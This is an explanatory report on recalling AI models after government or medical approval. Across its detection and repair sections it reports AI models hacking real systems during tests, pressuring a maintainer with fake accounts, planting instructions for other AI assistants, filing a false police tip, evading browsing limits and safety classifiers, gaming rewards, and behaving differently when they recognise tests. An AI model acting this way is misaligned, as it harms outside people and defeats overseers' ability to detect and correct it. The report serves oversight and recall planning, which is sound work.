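# Recalling an AI model after it has been approved for classified or regulated use

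## What it means to recall a model that has been officially approved

An AI model on a US government network or in a medical device is usually part of a larger system, which an official or regulator must approve before anyone may use it. A recall is any action after that approval that takes a faulty model out of use or corrects it where it is already running. Most recalls involve both stopping the model and replacing it. An administrator can often stop a model in minutes, because doing so seldom requires a new approval. A replacement usually does require one, or at least a fresh assessment, which can take months. In the meantime, the people who relied on the model must do without it or keep using it knowing that it is faulty.

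The rules for federal computer systems, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contain both halves of this asymmetry. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, published in 2018, a system that is already running must halt all activity if the responsible official denies it authorization. An official can also rescind an earlier approval when monitoring reveals an unacceptable rise in risk, according to NIST (2021), a set of answers to common questions about the framework. The system may run again once its owner has reduced the deficiencies to an acceptable level and the official has authorized it again. There is no interim approval in the meantime, only a short-term authorization for testing.

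Replacing a recalled model does not always require the full authorization process. According to DoD (2025), the Department of Defense's guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems, adding a model to an already approved system will typically not require a new authorization of the whole system. Cybersecurity staff must still assess the model first. The official responsible for the system, not the operator, then decides whether the model changes the risk enough to require a new authorization.

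### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, so a developer that has handed out copies cannot stop others from using it by shutting down its own servers.

A misaligned model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developer and operator did not intend. A model that labels a truck in a blurred satellite photograph as a tank has only made a mistake, whereas one that gets around an access restriction to finish a task is misaligned. Operators can often manage mistakes by measuring the error rate and checking the output, but this works less well against misalignment, because a misaligned model may behave differently when tested. In *Deployment corrections*, a plan for responding to dangerous models after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expect some faults to surface only in use, partly because a deceptive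 model might recognize an evaluation and behave well until it is over.

Accreditation means any official approval that a system must have before people may use it. On government networks, the usual form is the authorization to operate, or ATO. NIST's glossary entry *Approval to Operate* defines it as a senior federal official's decision to let a system run and to explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation. This person, called the authorizing official, must be a government employee and cannot delegate the decision to accept the risk, though contractors may carry out assessments.

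A recall may be a withdrawal, which ends all use of a model, with or without a replacement, or a rollback to a previously used version. Rollback is attractive because operators already know how the earlier version behaves, but that version may share the fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allowed for pulling previous versions along with the current one when nobody can tell whether going back would solve the problem. US medical-device regulation already uses "recall" broadly enough to include a maker correcting a device in place at the hospital. The nearest formal equivalents on government networks are denial and rescission of an authorization. These apply to a whole system, but an operator may also remove one model and leave the rest of the system running under its existing approval.

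### The five intervals

The length of a recall is the sum of five intervals.

| Interval | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | the faulty model enters use | someone finds the fault |
| Notice | someone finds the fault | the people who run the model learn of it |
| Decision | the people who run the model learn of it | someone with the authority to act orders action |
| Switch-off | the order goes out | the last copy stops running |
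| Restoration | the last copy stops running | users have an approved, working service again |

Accreditation delays restoration most directly, because a repaired model can be technically ready but not yet approved for use. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of the ATO process from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes a former intelligence officer on critical software fixes that were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". The officer believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths. This is one person's account and concerns ordinary software, but a repaired model on a government network needs approval from the same officials.

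Notice and decision can also take longer, because a model that runs under several authorizations has several sets of operators to warn and several officials who must each decide. Detection is the only interval that accreditation might shorten. Pentagon policy requires operators to monitor the AI systems they run, and DoD says this monitoring should catch, among other things, departures from a model's expected, trained behavior. But an authorizing official may accept the risk of not monitoring in some cases if the official documents the reasons.

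The last interval, restoration, often determines how long the faulty model runs, because users may keep the model on until a replacement is ready. For example, a military unit might be able to turn a model off in an hour but need ninety days to get a replacement accredited. If the commander orders the model off at once, the unit runs it for one more hour and then has no model for about ninety days. If the commander waits for the replacement, the unit never loses service but runs the faulty model for the whole ninety days. Choosing a date in between divides the same ninety days between faulty service and no service. Waiting therefore shortens restoration but lengthens switch-off. The only way to reduce both faulty service and lost service is to have the replacement ready sooner.

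Operators have good reasons to delay shutting down a model. A shutdown can break every application built on the model, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that in some industries this could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. Their two examples of quick shutdowns involved models that nobody yet depended on. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to shut models down quickly as customers built more on top of them.

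The best-known government case since then fits that expectation, although no fault in the model caused it. After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was still moving its last classified work to other vendors' models in September. It stopped using Anthropic's tools only in October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). One would hope that a department would act faster if the model itself were dangerous, but that is an open question, and replacing the model would take much the same work.

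### Who can physically switch the model off

How long it takes to switch off a recalled model depends first on where its weights are stored. Legal authority to order a shutdown is of little use without access to the machine, and the person who has access may not have that authority.

In the simplest arrangement, the vendor keeps the model's weights on servers it controls, and users send requests over a network. The vendor can then stop the model for everyone at once. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 after US officials ordered it to limit foreign access to them. An agency that uses a vendor-hosted model can stop sending requests, but it cannot turn the model off for anyone else. It also cannot keep the model running if the vendor decides to stop it, which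 is a risk for an agency that has no alternative.

Much government work runs in a government cloud region, a set of data centers that a commercial cloud company reserves for public agencies. The cloud company operates the machines, and the model's developer may have no direct access to them. The cloud company can shut the service down for every customer, and each agency can shut off its own use. Under NIST's framework, an agency that uses another organization's approved cloud service can issue an "authorization to use", in which it accepts the risk of its own use and relies on the provider's authorization to operate for the rest. The provider must tell its customers about significant changes to the service that may affect its security. A developer that finds a fault in its model may therefore have to persuade a cloud company or a series of agencies to act.

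On an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet, the developer cannot reach the model. Local administrators hold the weights and run the model, and only they can shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues limited their scheme of corrections to models whose developer, or another party upstream of the users, still controls access. They called such corrections largely unenforceable for openly released models, because the developer no longer controls the weights. An air-gapped copy puts the developer in a similar position, although its holder is a known government body under orders. Some classified cloud regions are also air-gapped, so the two arrangements overlap, and in practice control depends on who has an administrator's account on the machines.

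Stopping an air-gapped model and removing it are also separate tasks. A stopped model can run again as long as its weights remain on a disk, and backups or other sites may hold copies. DoD disposal rules cover the model's weights, data, test results and software containers, and any web applications that use it. Staff must sanitize or destroy the storage to National Security Agency standards. In a cloud, they can instead destroy the encryption keys, which leaves the stored data unreadable.

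A maker may build the model into a device, such as a scanner, an infusion pump or a drone. The model runs on the device's own chip, often with no connection to the model's developer. Whoever is at the device can turn it off, but may lose the use of the whole machine. Some scanners can still produce images with their AI features disabled, but a scanner that needs a model to reconstruct the image cannot. If the device has a network connection, the maker may be able to disable or replace the model remotely. Otherwise somebody has to find every unit, and the recall is not complete until the last one stops running the model.

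### What the approval covers

An ATO covers people, processes and technology together, in one particular system and for one particular mission. The same software with different users doing a different job currently needs a separate ATO. People outside the process often imagine that the government approves the model itself, as it might approve a drug, and that withdrawing the approval would end the model's use. According to Carroll, program managers and contractors also get this wrong, and take an ATO from another program, or a place on a list of approved software, as permission for their own program.

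Under Pentagon guidance, models do not need an ATO, "but the actual system infrastructure layer does", meaning the hardware or cloud environment on which the model runs. Evidence about the model goes into that system's file. An approved system may therefore contain several models, and the same model may be used in many approved systems.

A single system can require approval from many officials. Carroll gives the hypothetical example of an AI-enabled drone swarm that Air Force, Army and Navy units all want. Each service divides its authority among officials by mission or technology, and the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of them. If the system contained raw intelligence data, it would also involve an official from the intelligence agencies' separate chain of authority. Even the unclassified copy on which the contractor develops updates would need its own authorization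 to operate (ATO). If the model in the swarm turned out to be misaligned, an order from one authorizing official would stop it only in the systems that official is responsible for, and the other officials would have to make their own decisions.

Officials can reduce the duplication by accepting one another's assessments, a practice known as reciprocity, although Carroll finds that it has fallen well short of its purpose. NIST also describes a "type authorization", a single approval for identical systems at many sites, and a joint authorization, which several officials sign and which stays valid only while they agree. Both could help in a recall, because one decision on a type authorization reaches every site, and a single official who no longer accepts the risk can put a joint authorization in doubt for all the signatories.

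An ATO also covers less than the phrase "officially approved" implies. The authorizing official accepts a security risk. DoD states that these officials are not responsible for a model's performance, though performance figures should inform their decisions. A system can therefore hold a valid ATO even if no one has established that its model behaves as its developer and operator intend, and a misaligned model may not breach any of the security requirements the official checked. The official could still act on the ground that the risk had become unacceptable, but would have to be persuaded that the misbehavior was a security risk.

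The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually lets moderate-risk devices onto the market through clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale with the same intended use. An AI device's intended use might be to flag suspected strokes on brain scans so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. Clearance attaches to the product, so it covers every unit the maker sells for that use, and a hospital that buys one needs no FDA clearance of its own. When the maker recalls the device, the recall can reach all of its customers at the same time.

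The decision to restore a device is also centralized. If a repair could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, the maker generally needs a new clearance, unless the FDA has already approved a plan that lists the change. Every hospital then waits for the same decision, whereas on government networks one official may let a repaired model back into service while another is still reviewing it. Each device also needs its own clearance, even if it uses the same general-purpose model as other makers' devices, so a fault in a model built into three devices may lead to three separate recalls.

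## Finding the fault and notifying the people who run the model

A recall cannot begin until someone finds the fault, and that is often someone other than the model's operator. The developer has test suites, monitoring software and records of its own use of the model, but only the operator knows what the model did on the operator's network. If that network is classified, secrecy rules limit what the operator can show the developer, so each may hold part of the evidence without recognizing it.

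### Why approval tests can miss misalignment

A model can receive official approval without anyone having tested it for misalignment. Even if evaluators did test it, the model may have recognized the test and behaved differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness." OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated software can give a test away. A convincing test for a classified system would therefore need something close to the classified data, which the developer's testers may not have clearance to see.

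In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure how often this awareness affected what its models did, using tools that read a model's internal states during automated audits. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that reached 6 was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic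 gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An official who reads a good test result therefore cannot tell how far to discount it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Tests can also miss misalignment because a model may describe the right conduct when asked and then do something else during a long task. The best evidence comes from a hacking exercise in July 2026, in which AISI had several models try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had real internet access, and AISI had turned off some of the usual safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted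 instructions. According to AISI (2026), the maintainer refused the code and no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. An AI agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked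 in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A model like this could pass an approval test built on direct questions. The experiment covered only cybersecurity tasks, so it is unclear whether the same gap between answers and actions would appear in, say, intelligence analysis.

### How a fault comes to light after approval

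Developers keep testing their models after release and search old records for behavior they missed. These searches can also miss faults, as one of Anthropic's did in 2026. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, but found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

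None of those searches could cover a classified deployment. Anthropic has told a court that it cannot see what the government does with its models on classified networks. If a misaligned model had behaved the same way there, the developer would have had no transcript to search, and the operator who had it might not have known what to look for.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. An operator that relies on the developer's safeguards would have little chance of finding such a gap first.

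A fault in one model is a reason to check related models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. An agency running Opus 4.8 would have had good reason to act on a warning about Mythos 5, even though its own model had caused no incident.

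The low rates for the newer Anthropic models may be misleading. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of these runs, but its successors did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the successors were better aligned or better at recognizing the test. This matters for a recall because a successor is an obvious replacement. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also ambiguous because in 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

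Operators can find faults by monitoring the models they run. Often a second AI model reviews the first one's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody yet understands their limits well. An operator on an air-gapped network may have complete logs, because it runs the model itself. It could in principle also read the model's internal states, but would need the developer's tools and people who can use them. An agency that uses a vendor's hosted model may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning.

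Many faults are also too rare for one operator to notice. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. At those rates, an office that receives a thousand responses a day would see, on average, at most one circumvented restriction every ten days and one clearly dishonest response every 500 days. A developer with millions of users could find both within hours, but it cannot count the classified office's cases.

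Even with better logs, reviewers could miss a misaligned action because the model's reasoning can make it look acceptable. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was a simulated character. It cited, for example, the project's instruction file for AI coding assistants, which a human programmer might equally well have put there. Anthropic's transcript monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify its actions. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues tested, 11% to 57% of the attacks in the replayed incident included explicit reasoning about harm. A monitor that looks for admissions of wrongdoing would miss many of the others.

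Outside researchers may find faults the developer overlooked, but they depend on the developer for access. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

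The METR review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, METR had more information than an authorizing official who has read only the public version. Outside researchers can usually test only the commercial version of a model, which may have different safeguards, tools and instructions from the classified one.

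Sometimes an incident reveals the fault before any test does. In AISI's case, the unsanctioned activity ran from July 25 to July 28, according to a technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Finding the fault therefore took up to three days. AISI later scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

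An air-gapped network would block that kind of attack because no data could leave for the internet, but this would also remove the warning sign. A misaligned model on such a network would act on internal systems, and the operator would have to notice changes to files, accounts or permissions. Explaining the incident afterwards would also be harder. AISI and Anthropic had to agree on terms that let a few researchers at each organization read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. If the transcripts were classified, the developer might not have anyone cleared to read them.

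### How long a warning can take

Even a developer with full access to its own records can take months to notice a misaligned action and warn the people affected. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken several kinds of unintended action on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

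In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic was running the model itself, had the records and faced no secrecy rules about sharing them with the police. A developer whose model runs on a classified network has none of these advantages.

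Anthropic considered the impact of these actions minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also built a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut detection time from months to seconds in the company's own test environments, but it wouldn't help on a government network unless the operator installed something similar.

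### The GPT-5.6 incident and the government release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to government users in August 2026, weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous digital attack. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported the release on August 4. Agencies could use the models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized by FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use.

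The attack appears to have been the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had made a security disclosure on July 21, which AISI later compared to its own incident, according to iTnews. In July, Kelley's outlet, Nextgov, reported that FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, had responded to the Hugging Face breach by telling vendors that were slow to fix security flaws to stay out of government. His warning was about vendors' security practices, not the behavior of OpenAI's model.

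More evidence came out as the models went live. AISI published its incident report on August 4, the same day as Kelley's article. The report described unsanctioned actions, including some by GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident on August 26.

It is unclear whether the incident affected the approval. The release went ahead, but that does not show that officials examined the incident and accepted the risk. The service was already authorized, so adding models to it may not have required a new decision.

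### Reporting deadlines

Several laws set deadlines for reporting harm from AI, although they cover different products and send the reports to different authorities.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device reporting | Device makers, to the FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health | Already in force |
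| US medical device reporting | Hospitals and similar facilities, to the maker, and also to the FDA after a death | 10 working days | Already in force |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | January 1, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | 15 days, 10 days after a death, or 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
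| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developers, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |

The medical device rules (Part 803 of the FDA's regulations) have the broadest reporting requirement for faults that have not yet hurt anyone. A maker must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions alone, so the maker may never hear of a near miss. Separate rules cover reports of corrections and removals during a recall.

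California's law covers much less of what this section has described. It requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false police tip would almost certainly not qualify. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

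The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the rules for these systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will apply from December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring or policing, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The reporting duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models is already in force, but it too covers only serious incidents, such as deaths, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure.

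None of these laws requires a developer to warn a US classified operator that its model is misaligned, or the operator to tell the developer. The California duty falls on developers, who can report only what they know. The EU Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The device rules could apply to a scanner in a military hospital, but not to a model that analyzes intelligence. A classified operator must therefore rely on its contract with the developer and on its own agency's rules. If the contract sets no deadline for warnings, the timing is largely up to the developer.

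### What a notice must contain

An administrator on an air-gapped network may receive a notice as a printed page or a file that somebody carries in, and may be unable to ask the developer questions without revealing something classified. The notice should be unclassified so that it can reach every site, and complete enough for staff to act on without asking questions.

The notice should first identify the affected versions by more than product name, because a site may have renamed the model or trained it further on its own data. The developer can include a hash, a short code computed from the weights file, so that an administrator can check whether a copy they have found is identical to the faulty one. A modified copy will have a different hash, so the notice should also state whether to treat modified copies as faulty. It should also list related models, with any test results, and state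 which ones nobody has tested.

The notice should next describe the trigger conditions, the circumstances in which the fault appears. For Mythos 5, these would include long hacking tasks, earlier failed attempts and access to outside systems. An agency that uses the model only to summarize documents, and does not let it run commands, could reasonably respond differently from one that uses it to test network defenses. The notice should also include the failure rate, the number of test runs and whether the model seemed to recognize the test. An unclassified test case would let the operator check its own copy, although a clean result would not prove that the copy is safe.

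The notice should also recommend interim measures until someone decides whether to withdraw the model. These might include cutting its access to other systems, requiring a person to approve each action, preserving the logs and searching them for specific signs of the fault. The developer should also warn operators about measures that do not work. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when its working summary included an instruction not to, so operators should not assume that telling the model not to misbehave, which may be their first idea, will stop it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would more often appear in the main instructions, where they might have more effect, but operators should test this before relying on it.

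A developer should send a recall notice before every detail is certain. It could list the affected versions it knows of and the interim measures at once, then correct the list later. Anthropic disclosed incidents in a similar way. It chose a faster search method for its first scan partly so that it could disclose incidents quickly, and the search missed the January incident. On July 30 it published the three incidents it had found, and on September 9 it added the fourth. Each recall notice would need a date and a number so that an isolated site can tell whether it has the latest one. The notice should also name a cleared contact, because the operator's logs may contain evidence the developer lacks.

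## Choosing between restriction, repair, rollback and withdrawal

After a recall notice, an operator can restrict the model, repair it, go back to an earlier version or stop using it. One recall may involve several of these. For example, the operator might restrict the model on the first day and install a repaired version months later.

### The five deployment corrections

The framework for this choice comes from a 2023 plan by O'Brien and colleagues, which sorts the ways of correcting a released model into five kinds. Four limit who may use the model, how often they may use it, what it can do, and what they may use it for. The fifth is shutdown. A developer can combine them. For example, in one of the plan's hypothetical scenarios, a company learns that people are running a political destabilization campaign with agents built on its model. It cuts the hourly quota for everyone except customers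 it has cleared in advance, such as emergency services. In the plan, rollback is a fallback for customers rather than a sixth kind of correction.

The times below are rough estimates for a model that one organization hosts centrally. On air-gapped networks each site has to make the change itself.

| Response | Time to take effect | What it leaves unprotected | Fresh approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
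| Limit users | Minutes | Everyone who still has access | Unlikely |
| Limit frequency | Minutes | Every task that still runs, at the same risk as before | Unlikely |
| Limit capabilities | Minutes for a setting, days or weeks for a new filter | Faults that the limit does not touch | Sometimes, if it adds software or changes a device's output |
| Limit uses | A day for the order, longer for everyone to follow it | Permitted uses, and staff who ignore the order | Unlikely |
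| Shut down | Minutes | The people who depended on the model | Not to stop, but usually to return |
| Roll back | About a day | Any fault that the earlier version shares | Probably not, if the approval still covers the earlier version |

Most restrictions need no fresh approval because the system then does less than the authorizing official has already accepted.

Later work is mostly about whether developers could carry out these corrections. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, found open questions about feasibility in all five categories. They wanted ways to shut a model down without breaking the services built on it, and noted that withdrawing or changing a model makes earlier research on it harder to reproduce. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four procedures that a hosting platform should document: slowing access, suspending a customer,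 retiring a version with notice, and closing the platform in a catastrophe. It adds rollback, but reports that four vendors offered only some of these measures. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends checking that an organization can deactivate a mission-critical system and cope with the consequences.

Developers' promises can be vague. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's policy allows rollback and, as a last resort, full removal from the market, but gives too little detail on what would trigger removal.

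There is also little evidence on which corrections work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. They added a category for corrective and restrictive actions because the scheme they built on had none. But they relied on news articles, so a recorded response could be only a promise, and they did not assess whether the responses reduced harm.

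Several of the five corrections suit misuse better than misalignment. Blocking a user who is trying to design a pathogen removes that user's access, whereas a misaligned model may misbehave for anyone. Limits on session length have a different weakness, because a model can go wrong before reaching the limit. In two of the incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, a model broke into real systems during what was meant to be a simulated hacking exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 found and attacked a real company only after about 1,800 actions, so a forced reset after 1,000 might have prevented the attack. But Claude Mythos 5 had committed to its harmful plan by action 67.

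Limits on use can also miss part of the fault. An agency might ban hacking tasks and keep the model for everything else, since Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. But that ban would not have covered the simulated software and data-engineering tasks on which Anthropic also tested its models. Anthropic deliberately made these tasks impossible to finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, though the rate in normal work is probably much lower because most tasks are not designed this way.

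### Repairs outside the weights

Some repairs do not change the model's weights. The developer or operator can add a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs, change the standing instructions the model receives with each task, or remove tools such as web access. These repairs can take hours or days, and the operator can undo them if they cause trouble.

Whether a new instruction works depends on the fault. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model acted against the company in about 69% of samples. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read data. A forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely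 to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the separate replay of the AISI attack, even an explicit prohibition did not always stop it.

Filters can be more effective, but they can also block legitimate work. Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers from its commercial models on three of the incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. The classifiers also reacted to the opening instructions, just because these described an offensive hacking exercise. Such a filter might block the whole job for an agency that uses a model to probe its own defenses. It may disrupt other users' work very little, and a classifier helped return Claude Fable 5 to service after its suspension in June 2026.

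Anthropic also tested a classifier that judges each action separately. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those in a third incident, which involved an internal research model. When blocked, Mythos 5 often tried something similar. Its workarounds were simple, and Anthropic expects the classifier would broadly have stopped it, although the company ran only a few such tests.

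Removing the model's access to a system is more dependable than relying on the model to follow an instruction or on a filter to recognize a bad action. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet. They were supposed to be, and the prompts told the models that they were, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An operator who withdraws a tool should therefore try to use it from inside the system and confirm that the attempt fails.

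On a government network, a new filter is still a change to an approved system, so cybersecurity staff may need to assess it. That should be easier than assessing a different model, because the filter is only one added component.

### Why a retrained model counts as a new one

Retraining changes the model's weights, and the developer cannot easily confine the effects to the fault. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that change after deployment, notes that a single model update can affect many tasks. An update can change which requests the model refuses, bias its choice of tools, or introduce a behavior that appears only later. A repair aimed at hacking tasks might therefore change how the model summarizes intelligence reports. Test results for the old weights are weak evidence about the new ones, even if the product name stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues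 wanted developers to test that the repair had removed the original fault and caused no new ones, ideally with outside auditors.

Testing for the original fault is harder. With an ordinary software bug, an engineer can often find the input that causes the failure, correct the code and run the same input again. A misaligned model may have no single faulty part to correct. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning, a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and found no definitive cause. The company suspects that training tasks that rewarded cheating explain some of the differences between its models.

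A developer can repair a problem more easily if it catches it during training, when no agency is waiting for the model. In February 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that hadn't mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, fixed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier copy.

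Even a large improvement can be difficult to interpret. In simulated hacking exercises based on the incidents, Anthropic ran each model 150 times and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into somebody else's system. The share was 82% for Mythos 5, 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. In every harmful run, the two newer models had said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on real systems, or they might wrongly conclude that those are simulated too. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are a poor guide to how often it would occur in an agency's daily work.

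Rare faults require far more testing. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 150 clean runs, the failure rate could still be almost 2%. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs, and even these would prove little if the model could distinguish tests from real use.

Developers may also fix the behavior they measure and miss related faults. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its tests of whether models resort to blackmail, but its Alignment Science Blog has since described other failures, in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. Training can also make a fault harder to see. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to hide what it is doing. If a repaired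 model no longer mentions breaking rules in its reasoning, it may still be breaking them.

### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had unintentionally made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. No outside official had to approve the rollback, so the case gives a rough idea of how quickly a developer can act without accreditation.

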